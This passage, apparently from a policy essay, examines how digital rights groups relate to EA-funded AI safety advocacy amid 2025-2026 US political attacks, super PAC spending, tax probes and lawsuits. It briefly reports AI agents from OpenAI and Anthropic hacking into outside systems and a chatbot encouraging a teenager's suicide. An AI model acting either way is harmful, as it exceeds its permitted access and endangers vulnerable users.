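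Another strength of rights groups is the breadth of their support, though other groups have this too. Their 2023 letter to Sunak was backed by union federations that the EA movement could not have mobilised at the time. By March 2026, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) carried the logos of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several Christian groups, alongside the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI. Union members worry about their jobs and may not care which philosophy an ally prefers, so a rights group that wants to speak for workers has to keep showing that it is useful to them.

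Local organising may be the hardest advantage to copy. The European fund says opposition to data centres has united people across the political spectrum because they face pollution, higher energy prices and an overloaded grid. It credits its grantees with slowing some construction. Residents have votes and can easily attend a council meeting, while a think tank in Brussels or Washington has no standing there. But decisions about a site give residents little control over which models a company trains there or how carefully it tests them.

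Even with these strengths, civil society groups need money to pay people who can inspect AI systems. The fund notes that EU technology laws assume civil society will investigate companies and report violations. If only 50 of the 310 applications the fund rejected in its accountability call were good, funding them at the average size of the grants it did make would have cost about €6.7 million. That is less than a tenth of what Humanity AI's members say they will spend in an average year, but Humanity AI's open call accepts only projects in the United States.

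## The Trump administration's attacks and the choices facing NGOs, 2025–2026

By autumn 2026, donors on both sides of the argument faced a hostile American government. Officials mocked effective altruism in public, and Treasury staff were reportedly planning to revoke the tax exemptions of left-leaning foundations and charities. These plans could do more damage than the mockery, though they got less attention.

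### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, began attacking the effective altruism movement, starting with Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that his White House colleague Sriram Krishnan joined in, arguing that effective altruists and the AI safety lobby were traditional allies of the left and were angry about losing influence.

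In November Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a billion-dollar network funded by EA billionaires (Roytburg 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict rules or a moratorium on advanced AI. She traces much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, and names Open Philanthropy as by far the largest source.

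The total is believable, since Open Philanthropy's AI grants up to 2023 and Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute alone come close to it. The donors' names are also right, but Bankman-Fried's money stopped when FTX collapsed in 2022, so he could not have been a funder in 2025.

Sacks had much weaker evidence that this money caused the distrust. He cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI did more good than harm. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 has the same two figures, but it also puts Canada at 40% and the Netherlands at 36%, similarly low figures that a campaign aimed at Washington can hardly explain.

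According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), safety donors focused for a decade on elite institutions rather than the public, spending hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade them to take existential risk seriously, and only recently began paying for social media videos. One campaign group, ControlAI, sponsored an episode of the YouTube programme SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the fears the billionaires talk about.

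Sacks also had a financial interest in the subject. A profile of him by the watchdog Revolving Door Project, *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), accuses him of steering policy to benefit an industry in which he has extensive investments. Those investments don't make his figures wrong, just as Moskovitz's old stake in Anthropic doesn't make warnings about AI wrong.

### The Pentagon's slogan and the "White House memo"

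The attacks became a campaign in September 2026, after Altman, Amodei and other AI leaders called for slower development. Trump said AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Scribner reports that the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and that Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes the administration's effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

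The Pentagon had a separate dispute with Anthropic, which earlier that year had restricted the military's use of its models, citing mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a "supply chain risk" and, as Forlini quotes him, complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" used to "strong arm the United States military into submission". He blamed effective altruism for what was mostly a disagreement over a supplier's terms. Digital rights groups have long demanded similar limits on surveillance and weapons for reasons unrelated to effective altruism.

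A week after the post, a memo about the movement began to circulate in the White House. The article carried by eNCA calls it "a White House memo", but *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work at the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and preferred "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". A passage on "the Anthropic knot" covers Dario and Daniela Amodei and Daniela's marriage to Karnofsky.

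Those family and professional ties are real, and Open Philanthropy had disclosed most of them in 2017. The "pipeline" is a hostile name for the movement's real fellowships and career advice. But the memo puts Dario Amodei at the foundation of a movement that Ord and MacAskill started, and he says he does not belong to it. The line about foreigners distorts a real belief. Effective altruists count a Nigerian child's life as equal to an American child's, and they give abroad because a dollar saves more lives there. The memo also mentions abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, though Curi and Caputo note that it doesn't directly tie these to Amodei.

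Other conservatives have published larger sums than Sacks did. An essay in Pirate Wires (2026) says that six EA-aligned grantmakers gave away $1.25 billion in 2025. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that the Bull Moose Project, an America First group, counted $5.9 billion over six years, and presents this as money spent on shaping the debate about AI. Both figures include spending on other causes, since a large part of Coefficient Giving's money goes to global health and farm animals, and the Bull Moose total includes left-of-centre politics and many kinds of non-profit grants.

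### Opposite complaints about the same donors

Digital rights groups use many of the same facts. AlgorithmWatch also objects that a few rich donors with an unusual philosophy have paid for staff in Congress. But Sacks thinks these donors want to burden AI companies with rules, while many critics on the left think the donors have been too helpful to the companies.

The AI Now Institute argues that governments' and philanthropists' interest in existential risk strengthened the state's relationship with the technology industry. Most safety measures were voluntary, and companies such as Scale AI helped set the standards for testing. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in the *New Republic*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth and building an oligarchy.

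AI Now's description fits the British institute, which depended on companies' goodwill to test anything. It fits SB 53 and the RAISE Act poorly, because those laws bind the companies. Sacks is right that EA-linked groups campaigned for such rules. But he also opposes most of the rules that digital rights groups want, so a rights group that repeats his account of the "doomers" is helping someone who would block its own bills.

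The administration's actions were less consistent than its slogans. In June 2026, three months before the Pentagon's post, Trump issued an executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees both as a turn away from leaving companies relatively free to act as they choose.

### The movement's answer and the polls

An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed "unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. Peter Singer (2026) wrote in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* that evaluators such as GiveWell had guided $1.4 billion in donations to charities expected to save over 340,000 lives, while the administration attacking the movement had cut foreign aid. He also argued that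 effective altruists had warned a decade earlier that AI might not do what people wanted, and that in 2026 AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside systems.

This is a good reply to the charge that the movement is a cult with no interest in living people, but it doesn't address the more serious complaint that a few donors pay for so many of the people who advise governments. Singer also cites *The Economist* for the claim that most people who know effective altruism's tenets support it, but people who bother to learn about a movement may well like it more than average.

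Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended an EA conference in New York that October, told AFP that without the movement's "pioneers" nobody would take AI safety seriously today. If he is right, Sacks is partly right too, because donors did help put the subject on the agenda, but that doesn't mean they invented the danger.

The government's campaign does not seem to have reduced public concern about AI. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and she found that hostility to AI appeared to have grown since the campaign started. Singer cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than two thirds were concerned about the pace of development. The hacking incidents probably did more to cause this concern than either the movement or its opponents. The polls don't measure how highly people rank the danger against other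 issues, and someone who calls it moderate may still vote based on food prices.

### Super PACs for and against regulation

Both the AI industry and its safety-minded critics spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, opposes strict regulation and had $100 million in backing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of its main donors.

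Its rival, Public First, supports candidates who favour safety rules. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, helped start it. While he was raising money, Gizmodo reported that some of it would probably come from Anthropic's executives and employees but not from the company. In February 2026 Anthropic itself gave $20 million to the group's advocacy arm.

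Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. He told David Weigel in Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that his opponents sounded "terrified", and the attack helped his campaign at first. Sledge (2026) later analysed the spending records for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of his findings, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) supporting or opposing Bores, who lost in June.

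After that the industry grew cautious. AI super PACs put only 5% of their direct spending into contested races in the general election. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash. It had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog says broke disclosure rules.

The results were poor for the industry. Its biggest bet of the general election lost in South Carolina, as did most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First, which was not a neutral observer, called this "a crushing blow". White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together spent $250 million and won the safe races, but that most of their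 money in competitive races backed losers. With so few competitive races, the results are weak evidence of whether AI influenced voters' choices.

Rights-based funders had no part in this contest. American law bars private foundations and the charities they fund from supporting candidates. Rich individuals can support them, so safety donors and AI executives have a form of influence that Ford and MacArthur could not match even with equal budgets.

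### Tax inquiries and subpoenas

The government's legal pressure has so far been clearest against left-leaning groups. In August 2026 the *New York Post* reported that Treasury officials were reviewing the tax exemptions of the Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center, the Council on American-Islamic Relations and other such groups, and wanted to finish much of the "crackdown" before the midterms.

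Senators wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 2 September to demand an explanation. They noted in their letter (Senate Finance Committee, 2026) that federal law makes it a crime for senior officials to ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to audit a particular taxpayer. The head of the IRS had testified earlier that year that Trump's remarks about his critics had no influence on the agency. According to *The IRS Has Launched at Least 4 Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (Walker, 2026), the IRS had opened at least four criminal investigations of left-wing groups by mid-November, following a directive that Trump issued after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

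None of the three organisations that the *Post* named is EA-linked. But the Open Society Foundations helped to found the European AI and Society Fund and are among the few sources of core funding for its grantees. If the foundations lost their tax exemption, they would pay more tax and have less to give, and digital rights groups in Berlin or Madrid could lose staff. Even without a ruling, a foundation that expects an investigation may avoid controversial grants.

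In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI put pressure on both camps by sending subpoenas to non-profits that had criticised its plans to restructure. The recipients included the Future of Life Institute and Encode, the youth organisation that co-sponsored California's bills, but also the San Francisco Foundation, a community foundation with no evident interest in extinction risk from AI. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. Even a small organisation with nothing to hide has to pay a lawyer to answer such a demand. NBC's report on the subpoenas prompted OpenAI's complaint about the Tarbell fellow.

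### Keeping a distance

A rights group can ignore EA-linked organisations, argue with them, take their money or work with them. Ignoring them is the easiest option, and most rights-based funders, including the European AI and Society Fund, have chosen it. Keeping its distance also makes a rights group harder for someone like Sacks to include in his "complex".

The protection is limited, as the campaign Humans First found. In March 2026 it brought dozens of people to a New York church hall to oppose technology companies imposing AI on the public. They included Joe Allen, an associate of Steve Bannon, and Jeremy Ornstein, who had become known in the climate group Sunrise. A month later the alliance of left and right was over. Amy Kremer, a Trump ally, took charge and relaunched the group as "grassroots conservatives". She told the Washington Examiner that the two sides worked in completely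 different ways.

Humans First had grown out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded. Some of Trump's supporters therefore suspected that wealthy donors were hiding behind a fake grassroots campaign. Kremer replied that the group was independent before she joined, that it had taken no money from Moskovitz and that she didn't know who he was. She was denying a tie to Moskovitz, and nobody has reported that he offered money for the group to refuse. A group in this position can help itself more by publishing a full list of its donors than by denying ties to one person.

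Distance also affects a group's audience, because an official who never hears a rights group explain how it differs from the Future of Life Institute may keep treating the institute as the representative of civil society.

### Arguing in public

AlgorithmWatch explained the difference at length. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, from the podcast of the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, does so more bluntly. When Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon, the newsletter told readers that "the enemy of my enemy is not my friend" and that they should not glorify a company aligned with effective altruists. It also repeated Gebru's description of the movement as "a dangerous cult rooted in eugenics".

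There is good reason to speak up, because a company that refuses one military contract still decides alone what its models may be used for, and the public shouldn't have to rely on its conscience. But this argument works just as well without the references to a cult and eugenics. With them, it sounds a lot like the memo Trump's adviser wrote a few months later, and a hurried legislator may not notice that one author wants stricter rules on AI and the other wants fewer.

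A group that criticizes publicly can also lose useful allies. Anthropic's terms on surveillance and weapons were close to the legal limits rights groups want. A group could have used the dispute to ask Congress to enact such limits, while still saying that it did not trust Anthropic. Public criticism is probably most useful when it is about money and access rather than the intellectual history of transhumanism, because officials can respond by disclosing who pays their advisers and inviting other people to meetings.

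### Taking the money on conditions

EA donors are short of organisations to fund, so digital rights groups could apply to them for grants. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), one of the oldest American digital rights groups, accepted $199,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2016 for its chief computer scientist, Peter Eckersley, to work on the social effects of AI. In 2018 the EFF helped produce a report on malicious uses of AI with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI.

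The grant was easy to manage because the EFF relies mainly on individual supporters and could have done without it. A group with a budget of €500,000 could manage a €50,000 grant just as easily. If it took €300,000 and the donor left, it would have to dismiss most of its staff, and they would all know this when they wrote about a company the donor favours. ProPublica lost its grant from Bankman-Fried's foundation, which shows how suddenly a donor can disappear.

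Sensible conditions follow from these risks:

- a ceiling on the donor's share of the budget, perhaps 10%
- payment in advance for the whole period of the grant
- publication of the grant agreement
- no role for the donor in choosing staff, topics or conclusions.

A donor could also give to a pooled fund, where it would be one of many donors and would not choose the grantees. That would protect individual groups from pressure, but the fund would face the controversy instead. Some existing partners might object, and a fund that promises money free of "corporate ties" would struggle to defend a gift of Anthropic shares.

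Harm to a group's reputation is the hardest consequence of taking EA money to estimate. A newsroom can avoid it by refusing the money, as Semafor in effect did when it gave up its Tarbell fellow, because it has other ways to pay reporters. A Polish or Spanish rights group on short contracts may not have other ways to pay its staff, and foundations that would like it to refuse EA money should consider whether they are offering an alternative.

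### The campaign against pre-emption

Groups can cooperate on a bill without exchanging money or agreeing on philosophy. The best example is the fight over pre-emption, a proposal for Congress to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The ban threatened the frontier safety bills in California and New York, as well as Colorado's law against discriminatory algorithms and many state rules on deepfakes, privacy and children's safety.

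Both camps therefore opposed the moratorium for their own reasons. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute testified against it in the House, and the progressive group Demand Progress coordinated a letter from more than 100 organisations. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbied against the moratorium, and Dario Amodei criticised it in the *New York Times*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

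Neither camp defeated the ban alone. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had objected to it, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who led the final move against it, wanted to protect Tennessee's musicians from AI imitations. An essay in the conservative magazine Compact similarly argues that the "vast force" the industry says is trying to slow it down consists mainly of parents, child safety advocates and state lawmakers with few resources.

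Concern for children's safety helped hold the coalition together. In September 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine, who are suing OpenAI, testified to senators about their 16-year-old son Adam, who had taken his own life after an AI chatbot encouraged him to. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that conservatives concerned about AI now discuss such immediate harms alongside existential threats.

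Ted Cruz and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, pushed again for pre-emption, this time in the annual defence bill. Axios' *Trump bets party, presidency on AI* (2025) reported in December that Congress had rejected it a second time and that the administration was turning to executive action. Days later Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The coalition opposing pre-emption had less power over the president's unilateral actions than over votes in Congress.

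The alliance could also break down over a compromise. Suppose Congress offered a national version of SB 53, with stronger testing of the most advanced models, in exchange for overriding all other state AI laws. A safety group would get most of what it wanted, while a rights group would lose Colorado's protections against discrimination and get nothing in return. Before joining such a campaign, a rights group should ask its partners to promise in writing that they will not accept that trade. Otherwise, its partners may benefit from its credibility during the campaign but no longer need its support when the final text is negotiated.

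### Public Citizen goes to court

A rights group can also use the argument about extinction without joining the people who developed it. Public Citizen, the consumer group Ralph Nader founded in 1971, and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

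This avoids several difficulties with existential risk arguments. The plaintiffs don't need to value future generations above living ones or defend an estimate of the probability of doom. They can ask why a business is allowed to sell a product that its own chief executive considers a possible danger to everyone. Altman and Amodei both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

The suit may well fail. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law normally have to show that they have lost money or property, but the harm at issue, human extinction, has not happened. A judge may also think that a legislature should decide whether to halt a whole field of technology. Even a victory would do little for people who lost their benefits because of a simple algorithm. The case also gives more weight to a danger that some of Public Citizen's natural allies regard as marketing.

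Still, the companies will find it awkward to defend themselves. If they argue that their leaders' warnings were only speculation, critics such as AlgorithmWatch can quote that argument the next time a chief executive tells a parliament that extinction is the risk to worry about.
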